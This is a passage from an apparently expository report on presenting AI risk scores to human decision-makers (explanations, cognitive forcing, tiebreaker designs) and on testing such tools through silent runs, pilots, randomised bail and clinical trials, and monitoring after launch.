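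Few tools show such intervals. The review cites six that do, and found only one paper that tested how a tool's stated uncertainty affected decisions. The tool in that paper expressed its uncertainty by answering "unsure".

Researchers have more often tested telling users how confident the AI is in its advice, for example "85% confident". This made no significant difference on average across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. It is still easy to add, and there is little reason to object to it if the stated confidence is accurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers may have to correct the figure before showing it.

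### Explaining the score

An explanation shows why the model produced its output, for example by listing the facts that raised the score or highlighting words in a document. Many designers hoped that people who could see the model's reasons would notice when those reasons were bad.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran an influential test of this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would almost always have done better still. The AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people, so people had little to add. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Each version of each task had about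 100 participants. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

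The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers then tried an adaptive version, which also presented the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but knowing that it might be wrong didn't give them the right answer, and their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

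Even explanations written by a human expert did not help, although people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the adaptive version with expert explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A designer who chose between the two by asking users would have picked the expert explanations, which took more work and had no benefit.

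The participants were lay people doing low-stakes tasks, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right. A caseworker might wait months to find out, or never find out. But there is similar evidence from specialists. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which dermatologists were no more accurate when advice came with an explanation than when it came without one.

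Explanations probably help most when they let people check the answer. If a model labels a beer review positive and highlights a sentence, the reader can decide whether that sentence is praise. In child welfare screening, an explanation such as "Four earlier referrals raised this score" is harder to use, because it may be true whether or not the child is in danger today. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that when people can't easily check an explanation, they take its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

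Showing the model's inputs has other uses, though. It would have corrected the caseworkers in Douglas County who thought that parents' criminal records had raised a score. In Allegheny County, where a fault made some database queries return zeros, a line reading "earlier referrals: 0" next to a case record showing six might have exposed the problem sooner. A person who wants to dispute a decision also needs to know what information it was based on.

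### Making people think first

If explanations make people agree too readily, a designer can try to slow them down with *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it in *To Trust or to Think*. Depending on the form, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer before the suggestion appeared, or wait 30 seconds for it.

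The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
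| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced over-reliance, but people without the AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, people made to reflect were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately, so they seem to have rejected more good advice too. Whether this is an improvement depends on which does more harm, following bad advice or rejecting good advice. The three forms of forced reflection did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

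Earlier evidence from medicine, without AI, was less encouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that doctors and AI share, cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Having people form their own view first should matter most when a model starts to fail, because they can compare its answer with their own. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants in Germany, who each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

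The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than people working without it. Only 12.5% said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

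Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every recording, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's initial answers were still about as accurate as before, though their confidence in them had fallen over the experiment. The drop therefore came from participants giving up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

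The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit from answering first than it is for harm. With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the reported spread, runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The paper describes its participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students, and only a sixth had used digital recordings of this kind before. They had no patient to examine and no other test results. The AI also failed unusually quickly, whereas a real model might fail more slowly, which could be even harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it impossible to tell which part of the fault caused the result in the last block.

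Specialists can also make the opposite mistake. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that looks for a dangerously narrowed heart valve on ultrasound scans. Five cardiologists read 200 scans, half of them from patients with severe narrowing, first without the AI and then with it. The AI had flagged every severe case and none of the mild ones. Without the AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. They improved only slightly with its help, though they read the scans faster and more consistently. Most of their errors were in patients whose pressure readings made the narrowing look less serious than it was, and those errors persisted even though the AI's results were correct.

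### Before or after the person's own judgment

The heart-sound trial makes it hard to recommend "decide first, then look" as a safety measure by itself, but there are other reasons to consider it. It gives people practice at deciding unaided, which may preserve their skills, and it records what they thought before they saw the score. If people and the model normally disagree on 15% of cases and the figure rises to 30%, something has changed, and a computer can detect the rise even if nobody on the ward does. In the trial, the participants who answered first produced this kind of record, although most of them failed to notice the fault.

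Showing the score first takes less time and can direct attention. The order may partly explain why teams in the Colorado trial benefited more from the score than caseworkers in Douglas County, who saw it only after reaching a view. That would fit data from Berger and colleagues, in which people whose first judgment conflicted with the AI's usually kept their own.

A team should find out whether its staff tend to follow the score too readily or rarely change their minds. Asking for their view before showing the score might help a little in the first case but could make matters worse in the second. The order may also affect who gets the blame in court, if jurors think differently of a doctor who looked at the scan before the AI analyzed it.

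### Showing the score only for some cases

Another option is to hide scores that are likely to do harm. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment became less accurate when they saw uncertain AI predictions, so a designer could leave those out. Similarly, MASAI's screening system marked suspicious areas only on the mammograms with the highest scores.

Hiding a score still gives information to anyone who knows when scores are shown. Suppose 60 of 1,000 reported families are dangerous, and a tool displays a score only for the riskiest 100, which include 30 of the 60. A worker who sees no score can infer that the family's risk is about 3%, compared with 6% for all reported families. She may relax, although half of the dangerous families have no score displayed. If the designer instead hides scores for uncertain predictions, a blank screen means "decide this one yourself". This is closer to deferral,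 and staff need to know this.

People can also choose when to see the score. The button in *To Trust or to Think* worked about as well as the other forms of forced reflection, and it saves time on cases where people feel sure. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so some of the people who most need the score won't ask for it. A safer version has them record a decision, then shows the score only if it differs greatly from that decision. This interrupts people less often, though they may still dismiss the score, as the cardiologists did.

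### Independent judgments with a tiebreaker

In all of these designs, one person decides whether the AI is right. In what Berger and colleagues call a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and the AI instead each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides.

One study compared the tiebreaker design with ordinary advice in 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The tiebreaker design was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). A second person had to decide in 22% of cases for book reviews, where agreement was easiest, and in 49% for fake hotel reviews, where it was hardest.

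Berger and colleagues also compared the tiebreaker design with 16 versions of explained advice. It was more accurate than 11, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51% of the time, so the person breaking the tie was nearly guessing.

The gains came because a tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. When people disagreed with the AI, they mostly stuck to their own view whether or not the AI was right. They rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but took it only 34% of the time when it was right, which wasted much of its correct advice.

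A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person alone and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If everyone's errors are independent, the tiebreaker design is right with probability

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers those where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third those where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. With advice, the probability is

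*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *R* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *T*

where *R* is the share of wrong advice that people reject and *T* is the share of right advice that they take, in both cases when they had disagreed with it. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 560, only the person is right in 140, only the AI is right in 240, and both are wrong in 60.

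| | Right when both were right (560) | Right when only the person was (140) | Right when only the AI was (240) | Total right | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 560 | 140 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| AI alone | 560 | 0 | 240 | 800 | 0 |
| Advice, at the measured rates (80% and 34%) | 560 | 112 | 82 | 754 | 1,000 |
| Tiebreaker with independent errors (70% and 70%) | 560 | 98 | 168 | 826 | 1,380 |
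| Tiebreaker, at the measured rates (47% and 71%) | 560 | 66 | 170 | 796 | 1,380 |

If errors are independent, the tiebreaker design is 82.6% accurate, which is better than either the person or the AI alone. With the rates that Berger and colleagues measured, it is 79.6% accurate, which is better than advice (75.4%) but slightly worse than the AI alone. This calculation is only an illustration, because the rates are averages over tasks with different accuracies.

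The difference between 82.6% and 79.6% comes from shared errors, meaning that the tiebreaker and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. If their errors were independent, the tiebreaker would be right 70% of the time whether or not the AI was right. Actual tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, because the cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too.

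Shared errors also go uncorrected, because the tiebreaker reviews only disagreements. In the table, the first person and the AI agree on the wrong answer in 60 cases. If that figure were 100, with each still as accurate as before, there would be 300 disagreements instead of 380. The system would look more efficient, but it would get 789 cases right instead of 796. A low disagreement rate can therefore be a sign of shared errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that hospitals audit whether their clinicians and their model fail on the same cases before relying on either to catch the other's mistakes.

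An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), worked out when the design can beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. The design does best when people and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If people's judgments closely match both each other's and the AI's, it can't beat both the AI and the majority vote at any level of accuracy. In six datasets, it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the majority vote, so it looks most attractive where two or three people already judge each case.

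Where one person now decides with advice, the tiebreaker design takes more staff time. In the example, it takes 380 more judgments to get about 43 more cases right, or roughly nine for each additional correct case. A hospital might gladly accept that for cancer diagnoses but not for routine reminders. The AI alone would be slightly more accurate and take no staff time, so the main reasons to use the tiebreaker instead are that the law requires a person to decide or that people know things the accuracy figures don't reflect.

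Better use of advice could also close the gap. If people in the example still rejected 80% of wrong advice but accepted 52% of right advice instead of 34%, they would match the tiebreaker at its measured rates without a second person. None of the displays above has reliably produced that improvement.

People did much better with a highly accurate tiebreaker than with advice, but slightly worse with a poor one. Since the tiebreaker sees only some of the cases, a clinic could give that job to a senior doctor and let trainees do the first reading.

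The main weakness of the evidence is that Berger and colleagues only simulated this design, by combining judgments that people had already made alone. In practice, a tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed and might be more careful, while a first reader might be less careful, knowing that someone else would catch disagreements. Also, only about 150 of the 1,229 people were clinicians, although they made 30% of the judgments.

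This design is also more vulnerable than advice to a bad model. It was about 12 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. At those rates, the design would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. The failing AI in the heart-sound trial fell below that level for half of the recordings. Separate judgments would at least make the failure visible. In the example, disagreements would rise from 38% to 50% of cases if the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, so someone monitoring that figure could switch the model off.

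### Comparing the designs

| Design | Evidence on accuracy | Staff time | Setting it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, as a natural frequency | Easier to interpret, but few deployed tools use it | Low | Staff who have other information and can weigh consequences |
| Risk level | Hides differences, and thresholds are often arbitrary | Very low | Sorting a list where every level has an agreed action |
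| Recommendation | Changed decisions in Kentucky, for better or worse | Very low | Quick decisions under a clear policy |
| Confidence or interval | No significant effect of confidence on average; intervals hardly tested | Low | Staff who can gather more evidence |
| Explanation | No gain over showing confidence; more agreement with wrong advice in two of three tasks | Moderate | Checking inputs, and decisions that people may dispute |
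| Score after own view | Less over-reliance in one online experiment; no benefit in the heart-sound trial | Higher, since people decide twice | Training, and monitoring a model for faults |
| Score for some cases only | Mostly indirect | Lower than showing every score | Models whose unreliable predictions are easy to identify |
| Independent views with a tiebreaker | Better than advice in all 10 datasets, but only in simulation | 22% to 49% of cases need a second person | Serious decisions that can wait, especially where two people already judge each case |

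Some of these designs can be combined, and a team can move from one to another in small steps. For example, a clinic that already asks for the doctor's view before showing the score has most of what it needs for the tiebreaker design. It would only have to stop showing the first doctor the AI's answer and send disagreements to a colleague. It could work out beforehand how many disagreements to expect from its existing records.

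## Testing the whole workflow before and after launch

Berger and colleagues only simulated the tiebreaker design, so a clinic that adopts it can't know how well it works until its own staff have used it. The same is true of a new threshold, alert or screen. A large trial is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with cheaper tests that can expose serious problems.

| Test | What the team does | What it can show | What it can't show |
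|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Runs the model on old records | Accuracy on those records | Whether live data arrive in time, or how people respond |
| Silent run | Scores live cases without showing anyone the scores | Accuracy on current cases, missing data, the number and timing of alerts | How people respond |
| Pilot | Lets a few staff use the model | Confusing screens, extra work, common misunderstandings | Rare problems, or whether outcomes improve |
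| Randomised trial | Lets chance decide where the score appears | The effect on decisions and outcomes | Effects in other places or years later |
| Monitoring | Tracks the system after launch | Changes in use, accuracy or skill | What would have happened without the system, unless some cases go without a score |

Few products go through all of these. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. Only three had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a review by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found that 70 of 86 trials had a positive result on their main endpoint.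 But developers may be more willing to run trials of tools they expect to succeed, so we can infer little about the untested devices from these results.

### Running the model silently

In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, the model scores real cases as they come in, but the people deciding those cases don't see the scores. According to *STEP* (2026), this can expose faults that are hard or impossible to find in past data, such as inputs that arrive too late.

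*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. In a silent run on 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney.

The team first suspected that the new patients differed from the old ones. The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84 without retraining. The test on past data couldn't have revealed this, because all of those images had the same format.

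Because the team had found the fix by experimenting with those patients' data, the 0.84 could have been too high. They retrained the model and ran it silently again on 711 other kidneys, where its AUC was 0.92. It still flagged about half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, which matters if a flag leads to an invasive test.

A silent run can also measure workload. *An Implementation Science Framework to Develop a Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes an alert for an inherited form of high cholesterol. For three months in 2019, the Mayo Clinic silently ran two versions, one triggered when a clinician opened a record and the other when a new cholesterol result arrived, and counted how often each would have fired at each site. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an English study, the silent run helped the team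 choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

The method works outside medicine too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a test of a model that predicts who will become homeless. In September 2022 the model produced a list of 100 people for a rental assistance programme, while staff continued to choose recipients in the usual way. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to what the researchers had expected. Only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance. The silent run suggests that the model could find people the existing process missed. It doesn't show whether rental assistance would have kept them housed, which the researchers planned to test in a randomised trial.

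A silent run also avoids the feedback loops that make accuracy hard to interpret after launch, because nobody acts on the scores. It is a good time to record how long decisions take and how often staff miss cases, as a baseline for later comparison. The run has to be long enough to include a useful number of events. With 70 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 89%.

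Before starting a silent trial, the team should also decide what to do if the model flags a danger that nobody else seems to have noticed. There is no agreed standard for this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how organisations oversee clinical AI, reports that silent trials have no formal guidance and vary widely in terminology and methods. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that one group writing such guidance wants silent trials to become mandatory.

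### Trying it with a few users

A model can pass a silent run and still fail once people use it. Bean and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature Medicine* that language models did well on medical problems when tested alone, but not when members of the public used them.

A pilot should test the system with the staff who will use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured whether people accept good advice from an AI and reject bad advice, and 20 of those studies used novices.

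The pilot should also resemble the actual job. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that show a clinician a case and an AI's answer, and record only whether the clinician accepts it. A doctor might reject the AI's diagnosis but order another test because of it, and the test might find the real problem. Such a study would count this as a rejection, or as the AI misleading the doctor. A tool can also look useful in such a study but, in practice, appear only after the doctor has placed the order. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest, for example, asking radiologists to write their diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient.

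A small pilot is good at finding common problems. If a screen confuses staff in 5% of cases, a pilot with 30 cases has about a 79% chance of including at least one case where this happens. For a problem in 1% of cases, the chance is only 26%. A small pilot also has far too few patients to show a benefit. A trial would need about 900 patients with the condition in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed cases from 20% to 15%.

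A pilot can still give good reason to abandon a model. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, after a pilot. Dropping a model at that point is much easier than dropping it after every office has come to depend on it.

### Measuring errors that nobody can see

A trial of a risk score in court has to deal with selective labels. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, the mistake never appears in the records. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trial can still measure the change in such mistakes, as long as the cases in which the judge sees the score are chosen at random.

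Their example is a bail hearing in which the judge chooses between two options. A *signature bond* releases the defendant without a deposit, while *cash bail* requires the defendant to pay first. The judge can make two kinds of error:

- *Missed rearrest*: the defendant gets a signature bond and police rearrest them.
- *Unnecessary cash bail*: the defendant gets cash bail but would not have been rearrested on a signature bond.

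The court can count missed rearrests but not unnecessary cash bail. Here are some invented results for 1,000 cases with the score hidden and 1,000 with it shown:

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no rearrest | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Signature bond, rearrest | 190 | 180 | −10 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 230 | −20 |
| Unnecessary cash bail, if 600 of each 1,000 would have avoided rearrest | 40 | 10 | −30 |
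| Unnecessary cash bail, if 800 of each 1,000 would have avoided rearrest | 240 | 210 | −30 |

Nobody knows how many defendants would have avoided rearrest if all of them had got a signature bond. But defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so this total is the same in both, apart from random variation. Some of these people got a signature bond, and the court can count them. The rest got unnecessary cash bail. So if 30 more of them got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, 30 fewer got unnecessary cash bail. The last two rows show that this holds whatever the total is.

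Let *FN* be the share of all cases that end in a missed rearrest, *TN* the share that end in a signature bond and no rearrest, and *ℓ* the cost of an unnecessary cash bail relative to a missed rearrest. Then

change in average cost = (*FN* shown − *FN* hidden) − *ℓ* × (*TN* shown − *TN* hidden)

If the two errors are equally bad, *ℓ* is 1 and the change is −0.01 − 0.03 = −0.04, or 40 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. The total number of errors is still unknown. With the score hidden, it could be 230 or 430 per 1,000, depending on which of the last two rows is right.

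The method requires no assumptions about how the judge decides, but the score must affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so the judge shouldn't tell them about it. Seeing the score in one case also must not change the judge's decision in another.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts for the 1,891 cases:

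| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

When the recommendation was hidden, the judge's decision differed from it in just over 30% of cases. Showing it to the judge raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5). The judge's use of cash bail hardly changed, at about 25% in both groups, because decisions stricter than the recommendation and decisions more lenient than it both became less common.

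Using rearrest for a new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions showed no significant change in missed rearrests, unnecessary cash bail or total errors. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could still have missed a worthwhile gain. With rates like those in the invented table, and no statistical adjustment, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. It would need about 6,000 cases in each group to reliably detect the 4-point gain in that table.

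The trial data also allow a comparison between the judge and the tool alone, even though the tool never decided a case. The tool's recommendation is known for every defendant, and the two have the same errors where they agree, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose police rearrested 50 of the 195 people who got a signature bond against the tool's hidden recommendation of cash bail. Following the tool would have avoided those 50 errors but imposed unnecessary cash bail on the other 145 people, a net increase of 95 errors.

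In the 89 opposite cases, the tool would have given a signature bond to someone who got cash bail, and nobody knows how many of those people would have been rearrested. If none would have been, the tool would have avoided 89 of the judge's errors but still made 6 more than the judge overall. If all of them would have been, it would have made 184 more. The true difference is between these bounds, which are closer together the more often the judge agrees with the tool's signature bonds. Data from the group that saw the score can narrow them further.

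With the real outcomes, the bounds showed that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The two mostly did not differ significantly in missed rearrests. The judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

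This result may differ from that of the New York bail study, in which an algorithm did better than judges, because that study compared the two at the same release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, compared with the judge's 25%, and a harsher rule will usually recommend cash bail unnecessarily more often. The result is therefore good evidence against following this tool's recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling who was risky. The tool might have looked better with a higher threshold for recommending cash bail.

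The same method can test a rule that the court never used. The team gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, which would also have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. They then looked for when showing the judge the tool's recommendation helped. Under the best rule, the judge would see it only for defendants with a warning of violent crime and fairly high scores on the other two risks, but this lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

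These results come from one county and from interim data covering about 40% of enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The method also judges each decision only by what would have happened on a signature bond, so it ignores the possibility that cash bail itself makes some people more likely to commit crimes and others less likely.

### When one case affects the next

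Only one judge took part in the Dane County trial, and saw the score in every even-numbered case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this arrangement can itself change how a judge responds. They describe three ways it could happen:

- *Exposure*: someone who sees the score in only half of their cases may ignore it in order to treat all cases alike, and would rely on it more if it were always there.
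- *Capacity*: someone who sees many high-risk warnings may stop responding to them.
- *Trust*: someone who sees the model make mistakes may follow it less.

How people respond to a score depends on the scores they saw before it, so the cases are not independent. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30% of defendants and judges would detain 20%. If judges always followed the tool, detention would rise by 10 percentage points. Now suppose the share of disagreements in which a judge follows the tool starts at 20% and rises by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of cases in which the judge sees a score. A judge who sees scores in half of cases would follow the tool in 40% of disagreements, and one who always sees them would follow it in 60%.

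For the capacity problem, suppose instead that judges start out following the tool at a rate of 60% minus 0.4 percentage points for every 1% of cases in which they see a high-risk warning. The table shows the increase in detention that a trial would measure.

| | Every judge sees the score in half of cases | Half of the judges see it in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure makes judges follow the tool more | 4 points | 6 points |
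| Warnings make judges follow the tool less | 5.4 points | 4.8 points |

A court that launches the tool will show the score in every case, so it needs the figures in the right-hand column. Randomising by case underestimates the effect in the first row and overestimates it in the second. Changing the threshold during a trial, or using a less accurate model, could therefore also change how people respond.

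Raji and Liu tested these ideas with the Dane County data by simulating several judges, whose behaviour they assumed. Under the exposure model, the way they assigned scores to judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The trial's researchers had looked for such spillovers between cases and found none, but Raji and Liu point out that the researchers' test shuffled the order of the cases. Shuffling doesn't change the share of cases in which judges see the score, so the test couldn't detect an effect of seeing it in half of cases overall.

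The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills randomised by family, so it could have the same problem. If seeing scores for some families taught workers what a risky history looks like, they would have made better decisions for the other families too, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

### Randomising by case, person or site

A trial can avoid some of these problems by assigning people or whole sites to have the score, but each option has a cost.

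| Assign the score by | Advantage | Main problem | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Compares each person with themselves, so it works with few staff | Earlier scores affect later cases | Occasional decisions, or staff who will see the score only sometimes |
| Person | Each person works as they would after launch | Needs many people, who may discuss the tool with colleagues | Large groups of staff who work separately |
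| Site | Includes effects on teamwork and shared resources | Needs many sites, and sites can differ a great deal | Alerts that reach a whole ward or office |

Randomising by person or site requires more cases because one person's decisions resemble each other. Suppose 20 nurses each handle 100 patients, and differences between nurses account for 5% of the variation in outcomes. If a trial randomly assigns each nurse to work with or without the score, the 2,000 patients provide only as much information as about 336 independent ones. Randomising by judge would be useless with only two judges, because nobody could separate the effect of the score from the difference between the judges.

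TRICORDER randomised whole practices, which made sense because a stethoscope in the consulting room changes how the practice works. Randomising by site is also better when patients compete for a scarce resource. If an alert moves one patient into the last intensive-care bed, a patient in the comparison group may go without one, and a trial that randomised by patient would make the alert look more effective than it is.

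Most trials ignore how people change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with it. They propose a design with four kinds of group. Some people always have the tool and some never do, while others start using it or lose it at different times. The design makes it possible to separate four effects. With some invented figures for the sixth month:

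| Experience with the tool | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Got it for the first time in month six | 78% |
| Had it from month one | 74% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 66% |

- The *immediate effect* of getting the tool is 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The *habituation effect* of having used it for months is 74 − 78 = −4 points.
- The *global effect*, the sum of those two, is +4 points.
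- The *skilling effect*, which is how well people decide without the tool after getting used to it, is 66 − 70 = −4 points.

An ordinary trial that randomised by person would report only the +4, but the other figures can help the team decide what to do. Here, staff benefit less from the tool over time, so the team should find out whether they have begun to ignore it or to accept all its recommendations. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, staff would need practice before using the tool on real cases.

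The design needs many decision-makers. In simulations where staff gradually came to follow the tool more, it needed more than about 175 of them to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising by case if the change was strong, and more than about 3,700 if it was weak. Few courts or hospital departments have that many. A smaller organisation could randomise by case and check whether the effect changes from month to month, but it would still not know what happens when staff see every score.

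### After launch

The model, the staff and the people they serve keep changing after a trial ends. In Kentucky, more than half of the early change in bail decisions had disappeared within about five years. Yet *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. Much of the advice here is therefore inferred from the failures described above.

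| What to track | Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Staff open the score in fewer eligible cases | Extra steps, login problems, new staff without training |
| Overrides | The rate jumps, or staff override right and wrong advice about equally often | A sample of overrides and the reasons for them |
| Outcomes | Missed cases or harmful interventions increase | Whether the model, the response or the action is failing |
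| Data | Missing inputs, or an unusual number of high scores | Changes in software, coding, equipment or population |
| Skill | Staff do worse on cases without a score | Training, and how often they practise unaided |

Data problems are the quickest to detect, because nobody has to wait for outcomes. If a model flagged 100 of 1,000 patients a week in the silent run, chance alone would usually keep the weekly number between about 80 and 120. If the number jumps to 150, either the population has changed or something is broken, and an engineer should look at the inputs that day. A daily count would have caught the kidney model's file-format problem almost immediately, since the model flagged everyone.

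Outcomes are harder to interpret, because a model that helps people can look less accurate. One remedy is to keep hiding the score in a small random share of cases and use Ben-Michael and colleagues' method to compare those cases with the rest. This works only for large programmes. A court with 10,000 cases a year that hid the score in 5% of them could measure the change in errors only to within about 7 percentage points. Withholding a score may also be wrong once a trial has shown that it prevents deaths.

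Loss of skill is easy to overlook because it doesn't show while the tool is working. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised this concern in a study, run at several centres, of colonoscopy by doctors who had got used to AI assistance. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the result. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on whether deskilling occurs as nascent, and note that there is still no settled way to measure it rigorously.

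An organisation can measure whether staff are losing skill by regularly giving them some cases without the score and comparing their accuracy with what it was before launch or, better, with that of colleagues who have never had the tool. A decline matters most if staff have to catch the model's mistakes or work without it. In Thailand, an internet outage halved the number of people one clinic could screen that day. If the nurses had forgotten how to read the images, they couldn't have screened the remaining patients themselves.

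### Deciding in advance when to stop

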